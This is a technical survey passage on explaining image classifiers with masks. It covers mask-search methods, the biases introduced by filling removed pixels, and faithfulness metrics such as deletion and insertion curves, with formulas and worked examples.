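The first term rewards a high $p_{\text{keep}}$, and the second penalises $p_{\text{cut}}$. Because of the exponent, lowering $p_{\text{cut}}$ from 1% to 0.1% still halves the second term. The other two terms are total variation and the average mask value $\bar{M}$. The weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$. According to Covert and colleagues, several other methods for selecting features are special cases of this approach.

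The combined objective tends to produce large regions, because a mask that destroys the prediction may have to cover every seal in the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal think their sharpest masks would make accurate outlines of whole objects. Such masks help locate an object, but they are a poor measure of how concentrated the evidence is.

Searching for a mask takes more than 100 steps per image. To avoid this search, a second network was trained on 250,000 ImageNet images to draw the mask in one pass, and it handles over 100 images a second. Its developers argue that a network that must serve many images will find it harder to tailor an attack to each one, although it could still do so.

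In early training, the mask network ignored the class it was given and always marked the main object. Dabkowski and Gal corrected this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. The network still learns which regions usually matter for a class, so it might mark an otter even in a photograph where the classifier relied on the water. Running the classifier on the edited image is a way to check for this.

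*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* also trains a network to draw masks, but only for sufficient regions. For an explanation $e = m \odot x$, in which the mask blanks out the rest of the image, it minimises a weighted sum of

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(e)) + \mathcal{L}_{KL} + \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lVert m-m^2 \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}_{tv} + \mathcal{L}_{rob}$$

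The first term compares, layer by layer, the classifier's internal responses $\phi_\ell$ to the full image with its responses to the explanation. The next two keep the class probabilities and the top label the same. The fourth is the area penalty. The fifth is zero only when every mask value is 0 or 1, which discourages fading the whole image slightly. The last two encourage smoothness and penalise masks whose label changes when random content fills the background.

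Matching internal responses is a stricter requirement than keeping the label, and it could make the mask include parts of the image that the decision does not need. Using random backgrounds brings the mask closer to a multi-context explanation, but only a sample of backgrounds is tested. The evidence consists of example images, with no formal guarantee.

In those examples, the mask's size depends on the penalty weights, even though the classifier is always the same ResNet-18. Heavy penalties on area and smoothness shrink the mask for a dog to a small spot. Lighter ones let it cover more of the dog and some background, and a still lighter area penalty lets it cover the whole dog. A mask that covers 2% of an image therefore reflects the chosen penalties as well as the network's evidence.

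### Preventing artefacts without smoothing the mask

Some methods try to keep fine detail by limiting how neurons in the network can respond to the edited image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* gives every pixel and colour channel its own mask value, and allows no neuron to respond more strongly to the edited image $e$ than to the original $x$. For a neuron with a positive response $h$, this means $0 \le h(e) \le h(x)$.

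The rule worked in one test, where the search started from a blank image and restored parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, to try to make the classifier label the image "limousine". The search succeeded only without the rule. The method can look for either necessary or sufficient regions and needs no smoothness setting, but it requires access to nearly every layer of the network.

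The rule blocks new responses but still lets the mask weaken existing ones. A deletion mask could therefore consist of scattered pixels that each weaken many neurons slightly, unlike any natural change to the scene. The paper's finding that deletion masks are sparser than preservation masks might not hold for smooth masks.

Kolek and colleagues take a different approach in ShearletX, which looks for sufficient evidence. The shearlet transform $T$ describes an image as a sum of small oriented strokes at many scales, and the mask acts on the strokes instead of the pixels:

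$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[f_c(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1-m) \odot u))\big] - \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert T^{-1}(m \odot T(x)) \rVert_1$$

Random noise $u$ replaces the removed strokes. The first penalty keeps the number of strokes low, and the second removes smooth patches that the classifier does not need.

Kolek and colleagues prove that such a mask cannot create new edges. At an edge, the strokes remain strong at ever finer scales. A mask can weaken strokes but not strengthen them, so it cannot produce this pattern where the image has no edge. The proof covers idealised images with unlimited resolution. To test real images, they took 500 ImageNet photographs and counted the new edges in each explanation as a share of the original edges. Unsmoothed pixel masks scored extremely high and smooth masks close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks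 on average, but had far fewer extreme cases than the unsmoothed masks. The score counts only edges, so it would miss misleading colours, and ShearletX can distort colour where the classifier does not need it.

The finer detail can help show whether a classifier needs context to recognise an object. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and left out the child, which suggests that the classifier can recognise a harp without a player. This tests only sufficiency, so the child might also have been enough.

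ShearletX took about 54 seconds per image in the paper's timing test, compared with 12 seconds for smooth masks. Its mask has about 3.2 million values for a 256 by 256 image, and each of the method's 300 steps averages over 16 noise samples. The result is a drawing made of strokes instead of a region of the photograph, so its size is hard to compare with the area of a pixel mask.

### Hiding blocks and segments

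A search can find a mask without gradients by hiding parts of the image and reading the classifier's output. Fong and Vedaldi describe an earlier method that finds a necessary region by greying out segments one at a time until the classifier gets the image wrong. Dabkowski and Gal describe a similar procedure that finds a sufficient region by removing patches while preserving the class score. Starting with 50 segments and removing the best one at each of five steps takes 240 runs of the classifier.

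Greedy searches of this kind have trouble when either of two cues is enough for the label. Under the rule "beak OR eye", hiding either patch alone leaves the label unchanged, so checking one segment at a time does not distinguish the beak from a patch of sky. The program may hide several irrelevant segments before it has hidden both the beak and the eye. Hiding the finished region changes the label, but the region may not be minimal unless the program also tries restoring segments it hid. The region also can't be smaller than one segment. The sufficient input subsets method avoids that limit by removing single pixels, but it requires many more steps.

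ReX, the tool of Chockler and colleagues, addresses the problem of backups by testing combinations. It looks for sufficient regions as follows:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangular blocks and runs the classifier on every combination of visible blocks.
2. It gives each block a responsibility score, which is higher for blocks that matter more to the label.
3. It subdivides the important blocks and repeats the test. If two blocks are needed together, it leaves one visible while it subdivides the other.
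4. It repeats the process from other random divisions, averages the scores, and ranks all the pixels.
5. Starting from a masked image, it restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

The paper describes responsibility in two ways that do not agree. Its definition gives a block a score of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of blocks in the smallest minimal working combination that contains it. Its algorithm uses $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other blocks one must hide before hiding this block changes the label. If the label needs two blocks together, the definition gives each 1/2, but the algorithm gives each 1, because hiding either one changes the label and $k$ is therefore 0. If either block is enough by itself, the definition gives each 1 and the algorithm gives each 1/2. The choice of formula can change the ranking of blocks and so the size of the region,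 but the region will still be sufficient because the last step tests it on the classifier.

ReX guarantees that the region it returns is sufficient for one filler, but not that the region is minimal. Its last step only adds pixels, so an unnecessary pixel with a high rank stays in. The ranking also assumes that important pixels lie in important blocks, and Chockler and colleagues say this assumption can fail for adversarial images. In their experiments, the regions averaged 3 to 5% of the image.

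A single ranking can also yield more than one region. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the rear tyre alone was sufficient, and a second region combined the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one.

The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to $2^s n N$, where $s$ is the number of blocks per division, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of random starts. If the last step restores one pixel at a time, that step alone takes about 2,000 runs for a region covering 4% of a 224 by 224 image.

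### Delta debugging inside the network

Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the parts that cause the crash remain. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a classifier's internal units, removing them until only those needed to keep the predicted label remain. In convolutional networks, the units are feature maps, each a grid of responses to one learned pattern. In vision transformers, they are patch tokens, the network's internal descriptions of small squares of the image.

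Suppose there are eight units and the label requires only units 2 and 4. The program switches off units 1 to 4, and the label changes, so it switches them back on. It then switches off units 5 to 8. The label stays the same, so it discards them. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the label, so the program tries units one at a time, discards 1 and 3, and stops at {2, 4}.

The search produces a sufficient set that is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit changes the label. Removing several units at once might still preserve the label, so a 1-minimal set is not always minimal in the sense used so far. For a transformer with 196 patch tokens, the search takes on the order of 1,500 partial runs in favourable cases and up to about 38,000 in the worst case.

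For networks whose last layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and say that the result is still 1-minimal. But this is not always true. Suppose three units contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1. If the program tests the positive units first, it keeps both, because switching off either one reverses the label. It then discards the negative unit, which raises the lead to 4. Either positive unit would now be enough alone, so a second pass would remove one of them.

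The guarantee also applies to units, not pixels. DD-CAM combines the selected units into a heat map and stretches it to the size of the image, which Khadka and colleagues acknowledge can make it spatially imprecise. In a transformer, each token already contains information from other patches by the layer where DD-CAM works, so keeping only the token for an otter's face still gives the classifier information from outside the face.

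### Counting changed pixels

Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, start from an image that the classifier gets wrong and look for a small edit that produces the correct label. Their method, XA-$L_0$, changes pixel values and does not delete a region. For photographs it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_1 \sum_i W_i\, \sigma(|x_i - x_i^{(o)}|) + \lambda_2 \lVert x - x^{(o)} \rVert_2^2$$

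where $x^{(o)}$ is the original image. The first term falls to zero when the correct class takes the lead, and the last limits the total change. The middle term is a soft count of changed pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.46 of a pixel and a change of 0.5 as 0.99. The weight $W_i$ is lower near edges, so the search prefers to make its changes there. Afterwards the program undoes changes too faint to matter, as long as the correct label remains.

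On 50 misclassified flower photographs, XA-$L_0$ changed fewer pixels than two older methods, and its changes lay closer to edges. The penalty favors changes near edges, so the second result is not evidence that the classifier relies on them. Kuriabov and colleagues chose edges because people notice them and because changing them can alter an object's shape. One of the older methods, SEDC, replaces whole segments, which explains at least part of the difference in pixel counts.

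The edits made by XA-$L_0$ resemble contrastive explanations, because they may give pixels any new value and may add evidence for the correct class as well as remove evidence for the wrong one. They identify neither a sufficient region nor a necessary one in the sense of deletion. The method confirms that the label changes, but not that the edit is as small as possible. Its preference for edges also would not rule out an adversarial attack that lay along them.

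### Guarantees and costs

Counting classifier runs is the easiest way to compare how much compute the methods use, although a gradient step uses more than an ordinary run because it also requires a backward pass.

| Method | Region sought | Guarantee | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | necessary | none on size | 300 gradient steps |
| Fong and colleagues | sufficient by default | smooth mask, area close to the chosen one | 9,600 gradient steps for six areas |
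| Dabkowski and Gal, trained version | both in one | none for a single image | one pass of the mask network, after training |
| *Activation Matching* | sufficient | none | one pass of the mask network, after training |
| *Fine-Grained Visual Explanations* | either | no stronger neuron responses | gradient steps, usually fewest for deletion |
| Kolek and colleagues | sufficient | no new edges in idealised images | 300 gradient steps with 16 samples each |
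| Chockler and colleagues | sufficient | keeps the label with one filler | proportional to pixels and random starts |
| Khadka and colleagues | sufficient, internal units | no single unit can go, if the search repeats its tests | up to about the square of the number of units |
| Kuriabov and colleagues | neither, changes pixel values | reaches the correct label | gradient steps and up to ten label checks |

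Most of these methods look for sufficient regions by default, so a finding that "2% of the pixels explain the prediction" usually means that those pixels are enough for the classifier to keep its label.

Mask sizes are still useful for comparing classifiers. If the same program with the same penalties produces much smaller masks for one classifier than for another on the same photographs, the penalties alone cannot explain the difference.

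## What replacing pixels does to a classifier

When a deletion mask lowers confidence, the cause may be the filler rather than the lost content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) give the example of a freight car that a ResNet-50 recognises with 83% confidence. A grey patch over part of the car lowers this to 39%, and greying out pieces of the background lowers it to 0.3%. On their own, these results would suggest that the classifier relies more on the background than on the car. But confidence falls less when a generative model fills the same holes with realistic scenery, so the grey probably caused much of the drop.

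### Masked photographs classified as crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for errors that come from the masking and not from the missing content. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 square patches and removed the patches one by one, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first. They tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They did not look for minimal regions.

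The ResNet-50 was tested on images whose removed patches were painted black. With half the patches removed, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its labels changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most new labels were largely unrelated to the original one. For example, the model labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

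Average colours, random colours and noise gave much the same result as black. Blur caused less bias, but it also removed less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the label of a completely blurred photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole images, their classifier's average confidence in the right answer was still 32%.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular explanation method, hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet-50 with eight filler colours. The top-ranked segments for different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen segments would.

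They also computed deletion masks with Fong and Vedaldi's method, using black filler and one mask value per patch. Blacking out the patches these masks ranked highest changed the ResNet-50's label no faster than blacking out random ones. The test could not distinguish a good mask from a random one, because it also used black patches, and almost any set of black patches changes this network's label quickly. The result therefore doesn't prove that the masks were arbitrary.

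### Dropping tokens

The later layers of a vision transformer accept any number of patch tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the removed patches before any information passed between tokens. This method requires no filler.

ViT-S kept its original label on many images even after large parts were removed, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Similarly, in 21,634 COCO photographs containing people, removing the people changed the transformer's predictions of other objects less than it changed those of a ResNet-50 with black patches covering the people.

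This comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black patches. It was much less biased than the ResNet-50, but more biased than ViT-S with dropped tokens. Both the architecture and the absence of filler therefore reduce the bias.

Token dropping has limits as a way to find deletion masks. Each token is either kept or dropped whole, so the method doesn't work with a gradient search that uses mask values between 0 and 1, and it cannot delete a region smaller than a patch. The remaining tokens still encode their positions in the image, so the network could in principle detect the outline of the gap.

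Newer work shows that a transformer is not safe if researchers go back to painting over patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on medical images. On brain scans, blacking out irrelevant patches pushed its answers towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each label $c$ on masked images, $p_{\text{mask}}(c)$, and on clean ones, $p_{\text{clean}}(c)$:

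$$\sum_c p_{\text{mask}}(c)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{mask}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

If a classifier calls 50% of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the result is about 0.37. A value of zero means the label frequencies have not changed, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its class scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz+b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that masked images get the label that the network gave to the unmasked version. This reduced the bias about as well as retraining did, and sometimes better, which suggests that much of the bias is a consistent skew in the outputs. In deletion tests, however, the corrected classifier could understate the effect of removing real evidence, because the correction is fitted to keep the original label even when the random mask covers the tumour.

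### A patch that adds a spider

Filler can also supply evidence for the object it covers. A ResNet-50's class scores are the average of scores from a 7 by 7 grid of image locations, and Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses this to read off a label for each location. In a photograph of a garden spider, the cells on the animal got the label "garden spider" and those on the web got "spider web".

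A solid mask can trigger the label of an object that isn't in the picture. When Karjauv covered the spider with one, several web cells switched to "garden spider", as if the classifier were using the web as a shortcut for the spider. Karjauv then used a generative model to remove the spider from the picture, and the web cells were correctly labelled "spider web". Putting the same mask on this spiderless picture switched some of them to "garden spider" again, and changing the mask's colour made no difference.

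This is one photograph, and Karjauv leaves the cause open. The whole image was labelled "garden spider" with and without the mask, so someone testing for a necessary region would have concluded that the spider was not needed. The pattern may extend beyond this photograph. Across the benchmark's garden spider photographs, the share with at least one background cell labelled "garden spider" rose from 33% to 67% when a mask covered the animal. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share rose from 33% to 72%. Without the spiderless control, nobody can separate the effect of the habitat from that of the mask in these increases.

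### Retraining on masked images

If masked images are a problem because they are unfamiliar to the classifier, one remedy is to train a classifier on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, under the name ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top share with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified training images. They argue that the replacement colour is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it as uninformative.

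The difference is very large. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.7% of ImageNet test images right. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar input and not from missing information. (The surviving pixels were scattered over the whole picture, so this does not mean that one small region covering 10% of it would do as well.)

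They also tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Accuracy began to fall early without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

A drawback of ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network. This matters a great deal for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag. If someone deletes the tag from every photograph and retrains, the new network will probably learn to recognise horses by their bodies, and accuracy will stay high. That result shows that the rest of the picture contains enough information for the label, but not that the original classifier used any of it.

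Jain and colleagues tried a milder version, training a ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random. The new network changed its labels far less under masking, and tests using black patches could now distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. This network still differs from the original, but anyone who plans to use deletion masks could train the classifier this way from the start and explain that one.

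### When the shape of the hole gives the answer

Retraining creates another problem, because a network trained on masked images may also learn from the masks. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. An accurate mask covers the object, but a retrained network can still answer correctly from the mask's position.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, then

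$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is all the class information in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the feature information, which the test is supposed to measure. It is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the mask information, which is what the mask's shape reveals about the class by itself. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already had the filled image. If the filler is a single flat colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is close to zero and does little to offset the mask information.

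Rong and colleagues tested how much information masks contain about the class by training a network on masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. The masks came from gradient-based importance maps, which mark individual pixels. A small, smooth deletion mask probably contains less information, since many different objects would produce a similar shape.

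The shape of a mask can also affect an ordinary classifier that has not had this kind of training. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered whole objects in ImageNet photographs with masks that followed their outlines. A black mask in the shape of sunglasses looks a lot like sunglasses, and a grey one in the shape of an obelisk looks like an obelisk. As a control, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner, which preserves the masked area but destroys the outline.

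Moving the quarters also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should normally rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with black or grey filler than with a masking method designed to hide the outline, so the intact masks were evidently helping the classifier. Filler can also suggest the wrong class. Under black masks, the classifier often mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse and the bee eater, a colourful bird, for a kite or a vulture. A flat filler can therefore make a necessary object look unneeded or exaggerate the effect of removing it, depending on the class.

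Training a ResNet-50 with grey patches only partly solved this. The network became much more tolerant of grey areas, but for classes such as sunglasses it still seemed to use the outline.

### Hiding the hole

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to address leaking masks. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a flat colour, but many more when they were filled using ROAD.

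ROAD also avoids retraining and uses about 1% of the computation ROAR needs. When the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a flat colour, the rankings of explanation methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of only 0.15. With ROAD's filler, the correlation was 0.84. Much of this evidence comes from tiny images in which neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. Averaging across a large hole produces a featureless smear that may be easy to notice. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry importance maps.

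Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking brings something like token dropping to convolutional networks. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer, it erases the hidden area and extends the visible content a short way into that area by averaging neighbouring values, so that the layer's filters are not applied across a hard edge. A location in the next layer generally counts as visible if any visible value contributed to it. The averaging step near the end of the network leaves out the hidden locations.

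With half of the image removed in random patches, an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly. Averaged over all amounts of masking, accuracy was 18% when black patches covered random places and 34% when they covered the most salient places first. Removing the important parts seemed to do less harm because salient patches lie together, while scattered ones form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, accuracy was 58% for random places and 48% for salient ones, as one would expect if the content mattered.

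### Filling the hole with a generative model

Another approach is to fill the hole with something that could really have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the confidence without a region $r$ as an average over all its plausible contents:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

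Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the photograph, and a generative model samples the missing part $x_r$. The search gives each pixel its own deletion probability, draws random masks from these probabilities, fills in the deleted pixels, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

They looked for both deletion regions and sufficient regions, and found more artefacts in the deletion masks. They suspect that a prediction is too easy to destroy, since raising the score of any of the 999 other classes will do it, and they used sufficient regions for their remaining experiments. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because their generator had learned to fill holes from their surroundings. When they removed a bird, it filled the gap with believable scenery, but when they kept only the bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. Newer generators may be better at filling in the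 background around an object.

To compare fillers, Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Filler over the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| generated scenery | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

Noise has the lowest figure, but that might be because it confuses the classifier, so a low figure alone does not mean that a filler is good. In another, more informative test, they placed a patch covering about 6% of the image outside the object's bounding box, leaving the object intact. On average, a grey patch changed the confidence by 9 percentage points and a generated one by 4.

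This approach has a weakness, because its result depends on what the generator fills in. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone deletes a dog's snout, the generator may paint a new one. A classifier that relied only on the snout would then keep its answer, and the snout would seem unnecessary. Generative deletion therefore tests whether a region contains something that the rest of the picture does not imply. This is a particular problem for shortcuts, because a generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier may have learned the same accidental pairings, and could put a spoon back beside the chocolate sauce.

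Recent tests have not found a filler without drawbacks. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far various fillers lowered a classifier's class scores and how far they moved its internal features from those of normal images. Fillers that removed more information also made the images more unusual, and this trade-off held for generative filling too. For most of the fillers they tried, the classifier assigned confident labels even to images made entirely of filler. They propose computing a filler for each network that sets its last layer of features to zero. This filler does better on both measures, but it would differ between classifiers, making the sizes of their masks harder to compare.

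Picard and colleagues also found that the problem is worse for sufficient regions. When they deleted pixels from a photograph in order of importance, most of the resulting score came from images that were still fairly normal. When they started from pure filler and restored pixels, most of the score came from very unusual images. Testing a sufficient region that covers 2% of a photograph means replacing the other 98% with filler, while deleting a region of that size replaces only 2%.

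### Checks before crediting the removed content

A few checks make it much more likely that a drop in confidence comes from the content that a mask removed:

- **Use several removal operators that fail in different ways.** Flat colours leave visible outlines, blur leaves information behind, and generators may repaint what they should remove. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, compares black patches, white patches, the darkest value in each scan, and masking inside the transformer's attention step. A drop that appears with only one operator is probably due to that operator.
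- **Compare with random masks of the same size and shape.** *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses random deletions matched in number as a control. For photographs the shape has to match too, because scattered patches do more damage than compact ones. If a mask lowers confidence by 60 points and the same outline placed elsewhere lowers it by 15, roughly a quarter of the drop could come from the patch.
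- **Use a classifier that tolerates masking.** This can be a transformer with dropped tokens, a convolutional network with layer masking, or a network trained on masked images from the start. Its labels should mostly survive when random background patches disappear. A mask computed for one classifier still has to be tested on that classifier, since a more tolerant one may rely on other cues.
- **Look at the new label, and mask a picture without the object.** A dog that turns into a crossword puzzle points to the filler. If the same mask produces the same response after a generator has already removed the object, as it did in the spider's web, the object's content cannot be the cause.

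## Scores for faithfulness and sparsity

Masking part of a photograph produces a single drop in the classifier's confidence. To compare methods over thousands of photographs, researchers summarize the results in scores. Some scores measure how fast confidence falls, some measure how much confidence the marked region can sustain on its own, and others measure how small the region is.

Most scores apply to an importance map, which ranks all the pixels by giving each a number. A deletion mask with graded values can serve as such a map. An on-off mask marks only one region, so it gives a single point on the curves below.

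### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two scores that are now most common. For the deletion score, the algorithm in Petsiuk and colleagues' supplementary material for *RISE* sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and runs the classifier after each step. If $h_i$ is the confidence in the original label after step $i$ of $n$, the score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed:

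$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A low score is good because it means the classifier's confidence fell early. Suppose two maps rank the pixels of one animal photograph differently, and the program removes a quarter of the pixels at each step.

| Pixels removed | Confidence, map A | Confidence, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
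| 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The areas are about 0.23 for A and 0.38 for B, so A scores better. The margin would be the same whether A's first quarter covered the animal's head or a watermark, because the score measures how well a map identifies what the classifier uses, not whether the classifier should use it.

Petsiuk and colleagues oppose grading maps against boxes that people have drawn around objects, so they designed the deletion score not to use them. If a classifier recognises cars by the road under them, grading against boxes would penalise a map that correctly marks the road. The deletion score avoids this penalty, but as a result even a perfect score cannot show whether a cue is genuine or a shortcut.

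The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A high area under the resulting curve is good because it means a few pixels were enough to bring the label back. Insertion therefore tests whether regions are sufficient for the label, whereas deletion tests whether they are necessary.

Petsiuk and colleagues fill in missing pixels differently for the two scores. For insertion they use blur, because an oval piece of a photograph on a flat canvas can look like a printed balloon. For deletion they use a flat colour, because the aim is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. But flat patches can fool a classifier on their own, so a low deletion score may partly reflect the patches.

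The best possible score also depends on the classifier. Suppose a photograph is cut into ten equal patches, and a map ranks the beak first and the eye second. If the classifier needs both, its confidence falls from 1 to 0 after one deletion, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.05. If either is enough, its confidence falls only after two deletions, and the area is 0.15. No map could score better in either case. A low deletion score can therefore mean that the map is good or that the classifier has no other cue to fall back on, and comparing scores between classifiers doesn't show which. Insertion, where higher scores are better, ranks the two classifiers the other way, with 0.85 for the one that needs both patches and 0.95 for the one that needs only one.

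The two scores also favour different kinds of maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of its own maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sharper maps scored better on deletion, while more spread-out maps scored better on insertion because secondary details help when the starting image is nearly empty. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely decide both scores. Researchers who choose a method by its deletion score will therefore tend to pick one that highlights small, sharp regions, and its maps could make a classifier's evidence look more concentrated than another method's maps would.

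### Other ways to summarise the curve

An older score measures the area above the curve. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, remove regions in order of importance and average the drops. For an image $x^{(0)}$ that becomes $x^{(k)}$ after $k$ removals, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

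where $f$ is the classifier's output for the original label and $L$ is the number of steps. Researchers then average the result over the test images. Here a high value is good, and map A scores 0.62 against 0.50 for map B. With many small steps over a whole image, AOPC is simply the original confidence minus the deletion area, so the two scores rank maps of the same photograph in the same order.

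Samek and colleagues also remove regions in the opposite order, least important first, which should keep confidence high for as long as possible. The area between the two curves is larger when a map correctly identifies both the most and the least important regions. If the filler is the same, removing the least important regions first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the area between the curves equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

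Confident images dominate the average AOPC, because a photograph with 90% confidence can contribute a much larger drop than one with 40%. Some later versions correct for the original confidence, according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026).

Studies also stop the curve at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists cutoffs of 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, although most studies use all the pixels. The cutoff can change which map scores better. A third map with confidences of 0.90, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05 would score better than map A if the curve stopped at 25%, but over the whole curve it would score 0.31, which is worse than map A's 0.23.

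The deletion score also depends on whether $f$ is the confidence or the class score before softmax. Suppose the original label has a class score of 5 and the only other label has a score of 4, which gives 73% confidence in the original label. If deleting a patch lowers these scores to 4 and 2, confidence rises to 88%. The patch would then count as evidence for the label if $f$ is the class score, but against it if $f$ is the confidence. Cai and colleagues call such features weak positive contributors.

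### Measuring how small a region is

Mask area is the simplest measure of sparsity. It is the share of pixels marked in an on-off mask, or the average deletion strength in a graded mask. Area alone cannot measure faithfulness, since an empty mask has the smallest area but deletes nothing. It has to be combined with the drop in the classifier's score, either as the area needed for a given drop or as the drop at a given area.

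The box test that Fong and Vedaldi used to compare their masks with other heat maps measures the area needed for a given drop. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, cut it off at eleven levels, and blur the tightest box around what remains. If $p_0$ is the original confidence, $p_b$ the confidence for the fully blurred image and $p$ the confidence with the box blurred, the suppression is

$$\frac{p_0-p}{p_0-p_b}$$

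The score is the area of the smallest box that reaches 80, 90, 95 or 99% suppression. If blurring the whole picture lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.10, then 80% suppression means a confidence of 0.26 or less, and 99% means about 0.11 or less. But if the fully blurred picture still gets 0.40, 99% suppression leaves confidence just above 0.40, and the label may not change.

Boxes make the test harder to cheat, because the fine pattern inside a mask has no effect on the blurred image. They can also be used to check a heat map directly. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the rear bumper of a truck, which another method had highlighted, the classifier's confidence in the truck rose from 72% to 85%. But a box around two separate spots includes everything between them. A mask that marks a bird's beak and feet gets a box about the size of the bird, however few pixels it marks.

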